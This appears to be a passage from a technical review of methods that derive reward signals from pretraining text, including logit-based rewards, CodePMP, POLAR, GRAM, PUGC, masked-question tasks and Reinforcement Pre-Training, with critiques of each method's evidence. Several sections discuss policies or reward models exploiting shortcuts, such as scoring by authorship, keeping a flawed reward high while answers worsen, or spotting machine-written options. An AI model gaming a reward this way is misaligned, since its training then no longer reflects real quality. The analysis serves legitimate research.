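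Fan and colleagues report that training a reward model on mathematical pages improved its accuracy on the safety pairs of RewardBench 2, by up to 5.4 points with their main recipe. This does not contradict the derivation. The model started near chance, and a reward model that only recognises relevant, coherent answers can still reject some bad ones. The base model's training data may also have included many refusals. A single safety score cannot show whether the reward model learned to prefer refusals where they are appropriate, and the formula gives little reason to expect that it did.

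Reward models trained on ordinary preference pairs have a related weakness. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested leading reward models on several reasoning datasets and concluded that they rely heavily on complete steps and learned patterns, without really understanding how the problem is solved. Unlike in-batch negatives, human labels at least contain judgments about truth and harm, though a reward model may not learn them.

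### Reading the reward from a model's own probabilities

A language model already estimates P(r | p), so training a reward model on continuations may be unnecessary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward. They extract it from the model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token before they are converted into probabilities.

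They treat the logit of a token as a soft Q-value, a term from reinforcement learning for the total reward to expect after taking an action, in a setting that also gives credit for keeping choices varied. The value V of a position is then the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over all possible tokens, and the log-probability of a token is its logit minus V. The reward for a token is its logit minus the value of the *next* position, which equals

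log p(token) + V(current position) − V(next position)

When we add these rewards over a response, every V cancels except the first. The total is the response's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the method ranks responses to the same prompt by their probability under the model.

This score lacks one term of Fan and colleagues' ideal score, −log q(r), so it still favors common phrases and short answers. A 10-token answer with probability 0.5 per token has a total log-probability of −6.9, while a 100-token answer with probability 0.8 per token totals −22.3, even though each of its tokens was easier to predict. Neither score separates likely answers that are wrong from likely answers that are right.

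Li, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that reinforcement learning with this reward should improve on the model that supplied it. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on a model's shortfall from the best possible result grows with the square of the response length for plain next-token training, but only linearly after reinforcement learning. For a response of 500 tokens, the bounds differ by a factor of 500, though a tighter bound does not guarantee a smaller shortfall.

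The larger problem is the assumption that the people who wrote the training text acted optimally for the true reward, apart from some randomness. If they had, likely text would be good text. But people repeat misconceptions, and those who write advertisements pursue their own rewards. *LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the same identity and concludes that pretraining implicitly constructs a reward for the logical consistency of the data. However, the algebra applies to any likely text, so a slogan that appears on ten thousand pages gets a high reward in the same way as a valid deduction.

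The experimental results are better than these objections might suggest, but uneven. On RM-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's probabilities were higher for the better response 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best of four purpose-trained models (70.1%). Prompting the same model to judge the responses gave at most 64.6%. The probabilities were most accurate in safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%). In mathematics and code, accuracy was only 56.7% and 53.2%, where guessing gives 50%. On the benchmark's hard pairs, it fell to 49.4%, while one of the prompted judges reached 57.8%.

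The safety result is weak evidence about raw text because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through post-training. Its probabilities therefore reflect the answers its developers wanted as well as those on the web. The reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt supplies part of the preference. On the same set of academic preference pairs, the model's accuracy was 76.9% with an academic prompt and only 32.0% with a literary one.

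Li, Xu and colleagues then used the method for reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a frozen copy of itself. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In their printed example, the model before training fails the problem, drifts into nonsense and starts writing Python code. After training, it gives a short, clear solution. Making probable text more probable should stop rambling, but it is hard to tell whether the training also improved the reasoning, because they do not compare the reward with an uninformative one. They warn that the reward can amplify the model's own biases. By their argument, a second round would change nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward it contains.

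The best evidence on whether to train a scorer or read the probabilities directly comes from image experiments by Li, Fan and colleagues, who tried both. On the VL-RewardBench benchmark, ranking by the 8B model's own log-probabilities scored 54.2%, and a scoring layer trained on edited captions scored 68.2%. They also used both methods to choose among 16 sampled answers to hard questions where the majority answer was often wrong. Log-probabilities beat majority voting by 9.2 points, and the two trained scorers beat it by 10.8 and 7.2 points. The scorer with the smaller gain had the higher benchmark score.

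### Which parts of the recipe matter

Fan and colleagues varied their recipe one part at a time, starting from Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the gains on RewardBench 2, in percentage points over the same model before training. "Other" covers everything except mathematics and safety.

| Version | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipe: batch of 32, FineMath, centering, cuts anywhere | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
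| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| InfiwebMath instead of FineMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| No centering penalty | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |

(In their comparison of centering, the main recipe has slightly different gains for mathematics and safety, +16.4 and +5.7.)

These figures are peaks along each training curve. In the last row, the parts must have peaked at different times, because the overall gain of 0.8 is smaller than the gain in any part, which is impossible for an average taken at one point in training. No single model therefore had all the gains in that row. Choosing the best point by its benchmark score also overstates every version's gains, especially for versions with erratic curves.

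The starting point also varies because a new reward model has a randomly initialised scoring layer. Before any training, five random seeds for the 3B model averaged about 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3 to 29.7%. Fan and colleagues measure each gain from the chosen seed's own starting point, which removes part of this variation. But they list only one seed for each model they trained, so differences of a point or two between versions could easily be luck. These include the 1.3 points for centering and perhaps the 2.4 points for FineMath.

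The effect of batch size is large enough to take more seriously. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the number of comparisons per batch, which grows almost with the square of the batch size. With the amount of text fixed, going from 8 to 32 raises the total number of comparisons from about 50,000 to 222,000, despite a quarter as many updates. In theory the ideal score does not depend on the batch size, but a larger batch gives a steadier estimate and a better chance of including a negative that is hard to reject. Performance outside mathematics barely changed above a batch size of 16, and safety fell.

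FineMath also beat InfiwebMath in earlier work on continued pretraining. The simplest explanation for its advantage here is that better text makes better pairs, although comparing two corpora cannot show which property of the text mattered.

Centering has stronger support from tests of choosing among answers than from RewardBench 2. Without centering, each part of the benchmark reached a higher peak, but the overall peak was lower because the peaks did not coincide. When the reward model chose among sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, centering raised the gain over the untrained model from 2.8 points to 5.4. Fan and colleagues suggest that centering suppresses occasional extreme scores. This is reasonable, since one bad answer with an inflated score can spoil a best-of-N choice. Their other argument, that centering stops scores from drifting, cannot explain this result,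 because drift that affects all the answers to a prompt equally leaves their order unchanged.

The choice of where to cut the text made the biggest difference. Allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence gave a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 0.8 for cutting only between sentences. Fan and colleagues attribute this to harder negatives. Their procedure for keeping sentences whole discards many passages, so a batch contains text from scattered pages. Cutting anywhere keeps neighbouring chunks of the same page, which are harder to tell apart. This fits both the derivation and the results on images, where the model learned little from negatives drawn from unrelated sources.

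Mid-sentence cuts are another plausible explanation, however. When the prefix stops partway through a sentence, the true continuation has to complete it, so almost every pair contains a precise test of grammar and meaning that the other version lacks. The versions also differ in passage length and in the markers added at the ends of sentences. A page has to run well beyond 1,536 tokens to supply several chunks, and the room-height page, as printed, is much shorter. An experiment that kept the mid-sentence cuts but never put two chunks of one page in the same batch would help to separate the explanations.

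The absolute scores are modest, especially for the small models. After training, the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 33.2% and 36.2% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25%. The Skywork reward models of Liu and colleagues scored 64.4% and 74.7% at the same sizes. Reward models built on Qwen did better than the Llama models, with 46.2% at 3 billion parameters and 57.0% at 7 billion. But Fan and colleagues report that none of their models gained more than 7.7 points on average. If that limit applies to the 7-billion-parameter model, it must have scored at least 49.3% before it was trained on any comparisons.

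### Choosing among sampled answers

A reward model can be useful despite a low benchmark score if it picks good answers from a policy's own samples. Fan and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from Llama chat models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and used the reward model to pick one. The tasks were GSM8K and MATH500, which test mathematics; ToxiGen, where the policy classifies statements as hateful or not; and IFEval, which tests whether it follows precise instructions.

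The 7B reward model produced large gains that often kept growing with the number of samples. The 3B reward model hardly helped the smallest policy but clearly helped the larger ones, mainly in mathematics. Fan and colleagues classify ToxiGen and IFEval as safety tasks, which is a loose use of the term. ToxiGen requires a one-word classification, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, which has little to do with whether those instructions are safe. Still, the gains show that training on mathematical pages also helps with other kinds of task.

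Skywork's reward models remained better in most settings. The 7B model beat at least one of them in several cases on MATH500 and ToxiGen, which is impressive given Skywork's 26 million curated pairs. Fan and colleagues report that the gap narrowed as the policy became more capable. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since a policy that is usually right leaves less room for one reward model to outperform another.

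Their summary measure can also make a reward model look better than it is. For each reward model, they report the best accuracy at any number of samples from 1 to 32. With one sample there is nothing to choose between, so the measure can never fall below the policy's ordinary accuracy, even if using the reward model to choose among more samples lowers accuracy. A developer would also have to fix the number of samples before seeing the test results. The full curves are more informative, and they show that scores trained without centering became harmful at large numbers of samples.

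### Training a policy, and the untrained control

In the last experiment, Fan and colleagues used the 7B reward model to supply the rewards for GRPO, and the policy generated eight solutions of up to 512 tokens for each problem. They used the answer key only in the final test. They repeated the training with two Skywork reward models and with an untrained control, the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with a random scoring layer. The control measures how much improvement comes from the set-up itself.

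| Policy and test | Before | Skywork 8B | Skywork 3B | Trained on web text | Untrained control | Control's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 0.268 | 0.419 | 0.439 | 0.420 | 0.399 | 86% |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 0.789 | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.823 | 0.812 | 68% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 0.423 | 0.447 | 0.465 | 0.437 | 0.428 | 36% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 30% |

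The last column is the control's improvement divided by that of the trained reward model. On MATH with the 3B policy, accuracy rose by 15.2 points with the trained reward model and by 13.1 with the control, so 86% of the gain did not require training on continuations. The share is lower in the other settings, but the gains there are small.

On their project page, Fan and colleagues note that the control was the weakest reward model in every setting and take this as evidence that the gains come from the learned reward. The ranking is correct but supports a narrower conclusion. Training on web text added 2.1 points on MATH and 1.1 on GSM8K for the 3B policy, and 0.9 and 0.7 points for the 8B policy. The 0.7-point gain is about nine of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Each figure in the table is also the best of five passes through the training data, chosen by accuracy on the test set. Four small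 differences in the same direction are encouraging, but repeated runs with new seeds would be much better evidence.

A random scoring layer can provide a useful training signal because it reads the internal states of a capable model, so its scores can follow real properties of a solution, such as whether it reaches an end. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group, which turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Even a reward with no information can improve some policies, for instance by making their existing habits more consistent. Learning to finish within the 512-token limit could by itself raise accuracy on MATH.

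On MATH with the 3B policy, the better Skywork model gained 17.1 points, and the control, with its random scoring layer, achieved 77% of that gain. A result close to Skywork's in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is good. The reward models differ more clearly on MATH with the 8B policy, where the better Skywork model gained 4.2 points, the one trained on web text 1.4, and the control 0.5.

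## Having models write the better or worse alternative

A continuation taken from another passage is seldom a plausible alternative to the true one, because it is about something else. A language model can write a more plausible one on the same subject. The corpus document then provides the subject, and sometimes the facts, but the practitioner still needs a way to decide which response is better.

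### Programs from a larger and a smaller model

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CodePMP*, decide by the size of the author. They wanted preference pairs for reasoning, which are scarce online, and chose computer code because it is logical, structured and plentiful on the code-sharing site GitHub. They make each pair as follows:

1. Take a source file from GitHub and have a model summarise what the code does. The summary becomes the prompt.
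2. Give the prompt to a coding model with 6.7 billion parameters, and mark its program as chosen.
3. Give the same prompt to a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the same family (DeepSeek-Coder), and mark its program as rejected.
4. Train a reward model on the pair with the sum of two losses.

Training combines the Bradley–Terry loss on the pair with the next-token loss on the chosen program. Askell and colleagues needed the same combination with forum pairs.

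Suppose the summary asks for a function that averages a list of temperatures and skips missing readings. The larger model might remove the missing readings before dividing, while the smaller one might divide by the length of the full list. The label preferring the larger model's program would then be correct, even though nobody had run either program.

The dataset covers 28 million files and 19 billion tokens. Chosen programs average 194.5 tokens and rejected ones 189.9, so a reward model gains very little from favouring longer programs.

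After this stage, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on labelled reasoning pairs and tested them on held-out pairs of the same kind. MathShepherd contains solutions to math problems. ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 contain questions about the logic of short passages.

| Test pairs | 1.5B, without code pairs | 1.5B, with | 7B, without | 7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathShepherd | 0.7226 | 0.8186 | 0.8777 | 0.9274 |
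| ReClor | 0.7580 | 0.7940 | 0.8620 | 0.8740 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 0.7538 | 0.7774 | 0.8263 | 0.8441 |

The mathematics result is strong at both model sizes. The 7B model's error rate fell from 12.2% to 7.3%, a larger proportional reduction than at 1.5B. Logic scores rose by only 1 to 4 points.

Pretraining on code pairs also reduced the number of mathematics labels needed. With 500 labelled samples, the pretrained 7B model chose among sampled answers about as well as a model trained on 40,000 without the code stage. The advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. The eightyfold reduction does not account for the compute used to generate two programs for each of 28 million descriptions, although the code stage, unlike the labels, can be reused.

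The benefits for best-of-N selection depend on the size of the reward model and on which model generates the answers. When the 7B reward model chose among 256 answers to MATH problems from a specialised mathematics model, the code stage raised accuracy from 61.4% to 69.0%. With the code stage, accuracy was 72.4% when there were only four answers to choose from, so the pretrained model also became less reliable as the number of candidates grew. With a 72B reward model and a weaker generator, the code stage did not change mathematics accuracy with four answers. With 256, it added 0.8 points on MATH and 1.5 on GSM8K. The gains in logic were larger, at 2.4 points on ReClor and 8.1 on LogiQA. A 72B model has presumably already learned most of the mathematics it could get from these programs, though that would not explain the LogiQA result.

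### What a reward model learns from two authors

The derivation for true continuations in the previous section also applies here. Let S(y | x) be the probability that the larger model writes program y for prompt x, and W(y | x) the same probability for the smaller model. Since every chosen program comes from S and every rejected one from W, the ideal score is

s(x, y) = log [ S(y | x) / W(y | x) ] + C(x)

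The score measures how much more likely the larger model is than the smaller one to write a given program, so quality affects it only where the two models differ in quality. A bug that both models write equally often doesn't change the score. If the larger model puts a certain kind of comment at the top of its programs four times as often as the smaller one, that comment adds log 4, or 1.39, to the score, even when the code below it fails.

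Suppose the larger model writes a correct program 80% of the time and the smaller one 50% of the time, independently of each other. In 40% of pairs, the chosen program works and the rejected one fails, and in 10% the reverse is true. In the other 50%, both work or both fail, so the reward model can learn only from style, clarity or efficiency.

A much weaker second model, with a success rate of 10%, would raise the share of correctly labelled contrasts to 72% and cut the share of reversed ones to 2%. But its programs might be so poor that the reward model could reject them on superficial features alone. Practitioners therefore want two models whose success rates differ enough to make the labels reliable, but whose programs otherwise look alike.

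Using two models from one family helps with this. Yu and colleagues compared models on several coding skills and found that, within a family, the larger model was better at all of them. Models from different families had uneven strengths, and the ranking was sometimes reversed. Models from one family probably also share naming and commenting habits, which leaves fewer clues about which model wrote the code.

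An ablation with human code fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues used the original GitHub file as the chosen response and a model's program as the rejected one. Pairs written by two models worked better on every test set, even though the human file was the only program that someone had actually used. Human files contain things that a summary does not ask for, such as licence notices and references to other files in the project, and a reward model can learn to recognise these. Some human code is also bad. Yu and colleagues credit the diversity and quality of the synthetic data, but they do not test which explanation is right.

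They also removed 10% of the description before giving it to the smaller model, so that its program would be more likely to leave something out. This did no better than giving it the full description. GitHub pairs were better than forum pairs for selecting mathematical answers, and their advantage was largest when there were many candidates.

The ablation of the loss is harder to reconcile with the idea that the comparisons are what matters. With the smaller reward model choosing among 256 answers, accuracy was:

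| Training on code | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss only | 82.7% | 36.2% |
| Language-modelling loss only | 82.3% | 37.2% |
| Both | 84.8% | 41.0% |

Predicting the larger model's programs token by token, with no rejected programs, was about as useful as ranking pairs. Combining the two was clearly better on MATH. Taking the most common answer among the samples scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 37% on MATH, so on GSM8K, the easier test, the reward model was barely better than a vote.

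Yu and colleagues checked the labels by asking GPT-4o to compare programs from the dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 75.12% of the time, compared with 71.56% for CodeUltraFeedback, a more expensive set of coding preferences. This agreement shows that larger models tend to write programs that GPT-4o rates as better, but not whether a reward model trained on the pairs relies on the same qualities or on signs of which model wrote the program.

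Gains on a general benchmark were uneven. With the code stage, the 7B reward model's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 94.1% on ordinary chat, but only from 50.2% to 53.7% on harder chat questions, and it fell from 52.4% to 49.1% on safety. The 1.5B model's accuracy on harder chat fell from 53.5% to 43.6%. Yu and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent, but these figures do not support that. A reward model that had learned to recognise the more capable author would show roughly this pattern, because it would do well when the better answer looks more competent and badly when a fluent answer is wrong. However, the low accuracy on harder pairs could also simply reflect their difficulty, so the pattern is only suggestive.

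The best-of-N results show that the reward model learned something besides authorship. All the candidates for a problem come from the same generator, so recognising the author cannot help to choose among them. On the coding test HumanEval, a single sampled program passed 71.3% of the time. Using the reward model to choose the best of eight raised this to 76.8% when its training included the code stage, and lowered it to 68.9% when it didn't. Part of what the model learned besides authorship could have come from the later fine-tuning on labelled pairs.

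A direct test would use pairs in which the smaller model's program passes its unit tests and the larger model's fails. A reward model that still preferred the larger model's program would be scoring programs by which model wrote them. Yu and colleagues report no such test and leave running the programs to future work.

### Making authorship the objective

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately train a reward model to recognise which policy wrote a text. Their method, POLAR, starts from the identity behind DPO, which relates the reward to the ratio of two policies' probabilities. They argue that a reward model must therefore be good at telling policies apart, and that it can learn this before anyone has judged which policy is best.

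They cut a prefix of up to 1,024 tokens from a pretraining corpus and draw two models from a pool of 184. The pool contains 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 snapshots of one model at different points in its training. The first model, A, continues the prefix twice and the second, B, continues it once. One of A's continuations serves as a reference, A₁. The reward model reads the prefix, the reference and a candidate, and should score A's other continuation above B's:

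POLAR loss = −log σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁) )

The method takes only the beginnings of texts from the corpus and ignores their true continuations. The labels don't reflect quality either, because model A is as likely to be the worse of the two models as the better one. Dou and colleagues even kept signs that a model was poor. When a model got stuck repeating itself, they shortened the repetition but left enough to show that the model tended to do this.

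With a large pool, the same derivation gives an ideal score of

log [ P(candidate | p, reference's author) / P(candidate | p, average model in the pool) ] + C

where C is the same for every candidate. If several models could have written the reference, the numerator is an average weighted by how likely each of them is. A candidate that the reference's author would write three times as often as the average model scores log 3, or 1.10. If the reference's author makes a characteristic mistake, repeating the mistake raises the score.

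The method gets information about answer quality from two sources. First, people ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts, and Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model with the best answer as the reference, the second as chosen and the third as rejected. Second, every prompt used for reinforcement learning comes with a good reference answer, written by a person or a strong model, and the policy's reward is higher when its answer resembles the reference. Obtaining these references makes the method more expensive than using a reward model that needs only a prompt and a response. In early experiments, references from different prompts with similar reasoning also worked, but Dou and colleagues have not yet tested this systematically.

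In reinforcement learning with PPO, the 7B version raised the average of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20 benchmarks from 47.36 to 56.33. A reward model based on the 72B WorldPM raised it to 49.64. The comparison favours POLAR, because only POLAR could see the reference answers during this training. A fairer picture comes from the ablation, in which Dou and colleagues trained another policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, with simpler versions of the reward model:

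| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Human rankings, no reference answers | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| The same after POLAR pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pretraining on authorship accounts for 3.15 of the 6.11 points gained with the smaller reward model, and 2.42 of the 6.69 gained with the larger one. Most of the larger model's remaining gain comes from ordinary human rankings. Training the policy only to reproduce the references was not enough, as it left the policy's average at 56.44.

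The benefit of pretraining appeared mainly in reinforcement learning. The reward models without pretraining were still competitive at predicting which of two answers people preferred. The 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR were also about equally accurate at this, yet reinforcement learning with the larger one produced better policies. Preference accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to pretrain the reward model.

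Training the 7B model on 3.6 trillion tokens of generated text took 912 high-end GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning it on the human rankings took half an hour on 16 GPUs. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of parameters lowered the validation loss by about 3%. That loss measures how well a reward model tells authors apart, so a lower loss is not by itself evidence of better rewards.

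### Learning from pairs before anyone has ranked them

An incorrect label can do no harm if the first stage of training has no labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, built a generative reward model, which reads a prompt and two responses and writes "A" or "B" to say which is better. Before it learns to choose, they train it to write both responses to the prompt, one after the other:

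first-stage loss = −log p(response a, response b | prompt)

In this stage, a reward model learns what kinds of responses a prompt gets and how a second response tends to differ from the first. Neither response is labeled the winner, so the model cannot learn to prefer one author. In the second stage, it learns from human preference labels.

GRAM is only loosely a method for corpus text, because its "unlabelled data" consists of 400,000 response pairs from an existing preference collection, with the labels hidden. Wang, Gan and colleagues note that a language model could generate such pairs for any set of prompts, but their experiments use the existing pairs.

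The second stage also uses label smoothing, which asks the model to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. If d is the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect label, the loss becomes

−log σ(d) + εd

with ε = 0.1. This is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a charge for confidence. It is lowest when σ(d) is 0.9, or d is about 2.2, so pushing the two labels further apart makes it worse. Smoothing limits the damage from mislabelled pairs because the model never has to become certain about them.

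With a 3B model, a generative reward model without either addition scored 78.8% on RewardBench. The first stage raised this to 82.1%, and smoothing raised it further to 83.6%. What the unlabelled pairs are about matters as well. Wang, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries:

| First stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
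| General pairs including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

They also looked for a sign of shortcuts that the CodePMP experiments did not cover. A policy trained against a flawed reward model can keep raising its reward while its answers get worse. They therefore scored the policy's answers with a separate "oracle" reward model, trained on preferences closely matched to the test prompts. During PPO, the oracle's scores began to fall early for policies trained with the other reward models but kept rising for the policy trained with GRAM. The oracle is a trained model too and could share some of GRAM's errors, but this is still a better check than accuracy on more pairs of the same kind.

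### Using the document to judge the answers

The methods so far discard the document once it has supplied a prompt or a prefix. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, a paper from the computational linguistics conference ACL, keep it as a guide for the judge. Their method, PUGC, has five steps:

1. Select a document from a pretraining corpus, such as a review, a blog post or a forum answer.
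2. Have a language model write a question that a reader might ask and that the document answers.
3. Have the same model check that the document really contains enough information to answer it, and discard the question if not.
4. Sample several answers from the policy.
5. Have a judge score each answer with the document as a reference, then train the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

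In their example, someone writes that a cast-iron pan is the best way to cook a steak, better than a grill. The question is then "What is the best way to cook a steak?", and an answer that recommends the pan is labeled better than one that recommends the grill. The label records that writer's opinion, which is why Tan and colleagues use the term "implicit preferences". For a question about a chemical reaction, the same procedure would test whether an answer agrees with the facts the author gave.

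When the same policy writes both answers, authorship can't distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. The judge may still be biased, for example toward long answers. When several answers tied, Tan and colleagues used the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the chosen one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

They used 60,000 documents and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

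| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 17.11% |
| Prompts from an existing preference dataset, no reference | 26.56% |
| Questions from documents, no reference | 31.12% |
| Questions from documents, each with its own document as reference | 35.93% |
| Questions from documents, each with a random document as reference | 16.74% |
| As in the full method, but without checking the questions | 28.92% |

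Random references eliminated the whole improvement, which shows that the judge's labels depend on the reference and that an irrelevant one ruins them. But without any reference, the method still gained 14.0 of the full method's 18.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on varied questions with a judge, and the documents helped mainly as a source of questions.

The reference document made the judge more accurate. On 202 pairs of answers for which GPT-4-Turbo gave a stable verdict, the judge agreed with GPT-4-Turbo 65.6% of the time when it could read the document, up from 55.2% without it. The reference also limited how much the policy's answers lengthened over the full training run, to less than 2%, compared with 24% when the judge had no reference.

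The choice of judge affected the win rate much more than the quality of the documents did. Tan and colleagues used Prometheus, a 7B model whose training included reference answers. When they replaced it with a Skywork reward model that ranked near the top of RewardBench, the win rate fell to 16.12%, below that of the untrained policy. With 25,600 documents, win rates stayed between 30.6% and 32.2% whether the documents were rated high quality, rated low quality or not filtered by quality.

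PUGC did not help with reasoning. The trained policy did worse than the original on GSM8K and on coding and debugging tasks. Tan and colleagues suggest that the corpus sample contained too little good material on math and coding, and that Prometheus had learned to judge chat rather than proofs or programs. The second problem is hard to avoid with any judge that cannot work out the right answer itself.

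### Questions with checkable answers

For facts and reasoning steps, a document can provide both the question and the correct answer. *Webscale-RL* (2025) extracts question–answer pairs from documents. *Golden Goose* (2026) masks a passage and has a model write distractors, which are plausible but wrong alternatives. The policy must then pick the right text from a list. Both turn ordinary text into tasks with a verifiable reward, so neither needs a reward model to judge the answers.

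Consider a paragraph from a physics textbook:

At sea level, water boils at 100 °C. On a mountain the air pressure is lower, so water boils at a lower temperature, about 90 °C at 3,000 metres. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook there, even though the water bubbles just as hard.

To make a preference pair from a passage of training text, a model first writes a prompt, such as "Why does pasta take longer to cook high in the mountains?" Two models of different sizes then answer it.

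| Label | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature, so the pasta cooks in cooler water. |
| Rejected | Mountain air is cold, so the water takes longer to reach 100 °C and start cooking the pasta. |

This is a good pair because the answers are about equally long and the rejected one contains a believable mistake. However, the CodePMP rule labels the larger model's answer as the better one, so it would have chosen the mistaken answer if the larger model had written it. Checking each answer against the paragraph before accepting the label would prevent that, but it would require another model call.

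For a masked question, a model removes the key step and writes three distractors:

At sea level, water boils at 100 °C. On a mountain the air pressure is lower, [missing text]. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook there, even though the water bubbles just as hard.

| Option | Text |
|---|---|
| A | so water boils at a lower temperature, about 90 °C at 3,000 metres |
| B | so water boils at a higher temperature, about 110 °C at 3,000 metres |
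| C | so water loses its heat faster, and needs longer to reach 100 °C |
| D | so water boils at the same temperature, but transfers less heat to food |

The policy reasons about the gap and receives a reward of 1 for choosing A and 0 for anything else. The mask has to cover the whole step, because if it removed only "so water boils at a lower temperature", the figure of 90 °C would reveal the answer.

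The distractors need checking too. "So water comes to the boil sooner" is a bad distractor because it is true, since the water doesn't have to get as hot. Training would penalize a policy for choosing it, even if the policy's reasoning was sound. One safeguard is to have a second model assess each option separately, without knowing which one came from the textbook, and to discard the question if that model accepts more than one.

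Guessing is a more serious problem than it seems from its 25% success rate. A policy that understands nothing and answers the question eight times at random has a 90% chance of getting some answers right and others wrong. GRPO then treats the lucky rollouts as successes and reinforces whatever reasoning they contain. These accidents should average out over many questions, but they add noise to every update. Giving more options reduces the problem, as does asking the question without any.

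The extracted form does that. From the same paragraph, a model could write "At about what temperature does water boil at an altitude of 3,000 metres?" with the answer "90 °C". The question has to give the altitude, because the boiling point "in the mountains" varies with height, and the checker has to accept 194 °F as well. Random guesses will seldom be right. But the question only tests a number. The explanation about pressure is more valuable, and it doesn't reduce to a short answer that a program can compare.

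Difficulty is easier to control here than in preference pairs, because the practitioner can first have the policy attempt each question several times. The practitioner can then drop questions the policy always or never gets right, since they produce no group-relative advantage. With four options, though, a guessing policy will get about two of eight attempts right, which looks like slight understanding of the subject. The filter should therefore require a success rate clearly above chance, or use the version without options.

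Masked questions can bring back the authorship shortcut. The textbook author wrote option A and a model wrote the other three, so a policy might learn to pick the option that reads least like a model's writing. Having one model rewrite all four options at similar length removes the most obvious clues. To check for others, the practitioner can train a small classifier on the options without the surrounding paragraph and test it on new documents. If it picks the right option much more than a quarter of the time, the wording probably reveals the answer. A large model would be unsuitable for this test because it could choose A by knowing some physics.

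Even a perfectly built question repeats any errors in its source document. If the textbook had printed 80 °C, the reward would penalize every policy that gave the right temperature. A practitioner can ask a strong model to answer without seeing the paragraph and drop the questions where it disagrees with the text. This removes misprints, but it also removes questions the strong model gets wrong, which are the ones a capable policy could learn most from.

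## Rewarding reasoning by how well it predicts the text

A policy that reasons before it predicts reads a prefix, writes several chains of thought (passages of step-by-step reasoning) and predicts what comes next after each one. Comparing the results with the true continuation shows which chains of thought led to the best predictions. This method doesn't need the wrong options that a model has to write for a masked question, or the second response that a preference pair requires.

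Suppose a textbook has the sentence "The train covers 150 km in two hours and then 90 km in one hour, so its average speed is 80 km/h", and the prefix stops just before the 80. In one thought, the model divides the total distance by the total time and gets 80. In another, it averages the two speeds, 75 and 90, and gets 82.5. Training reinforces the first thought, although nobody labelled either of them and the textbook doesn't include this reasoning.

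Three groups published methods of this kind between June and October 2025. The methods differ mainly in how they score a prediction: by an exact match with the next tokens, by a match in meaning with the next sentence, or by the rise in the probability of the next token.

### An exact match with the next tokens

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) in June. Each training step works as follows:

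1. Take a position in a text and give the policy everything before it.
2. Sample eight responses, each with a chain of thought and a final prediction in a box.
3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the start of the true continuation, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the policy with GRPO.

A prediction can have any length, so step 3 needs a rule for what counts as a match. Dong and colleagues require the prediction to be identical, byte for byte, to the beginning of the true continuation and to stop where a token ends. In plain English text, a byte is one character. One of their examples is "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared". If the prefix ends at "charge" and each following word is one token with its leading space, the next three tokens end after 5, 9 and 19 bytes.

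| Prediction | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| " size" | 1 | Matches and stops at the end of a token |
| " size and" | 1 | Matches and stops at the end of a token |
| " si" | 0 | Stops inside a token |
| "size" | 0 | Lacks the leading space |
| " magnitude" | 0 | Means nearly the same but is a different word |

A longer prediction gets no more reward than a short one and is more likely to be wrong, so the rule favours predicting a single token. Dong and colleagues also tried checking only the first token, and giving wrong tokens partial credit equal to their probability. These versions worked about as well.

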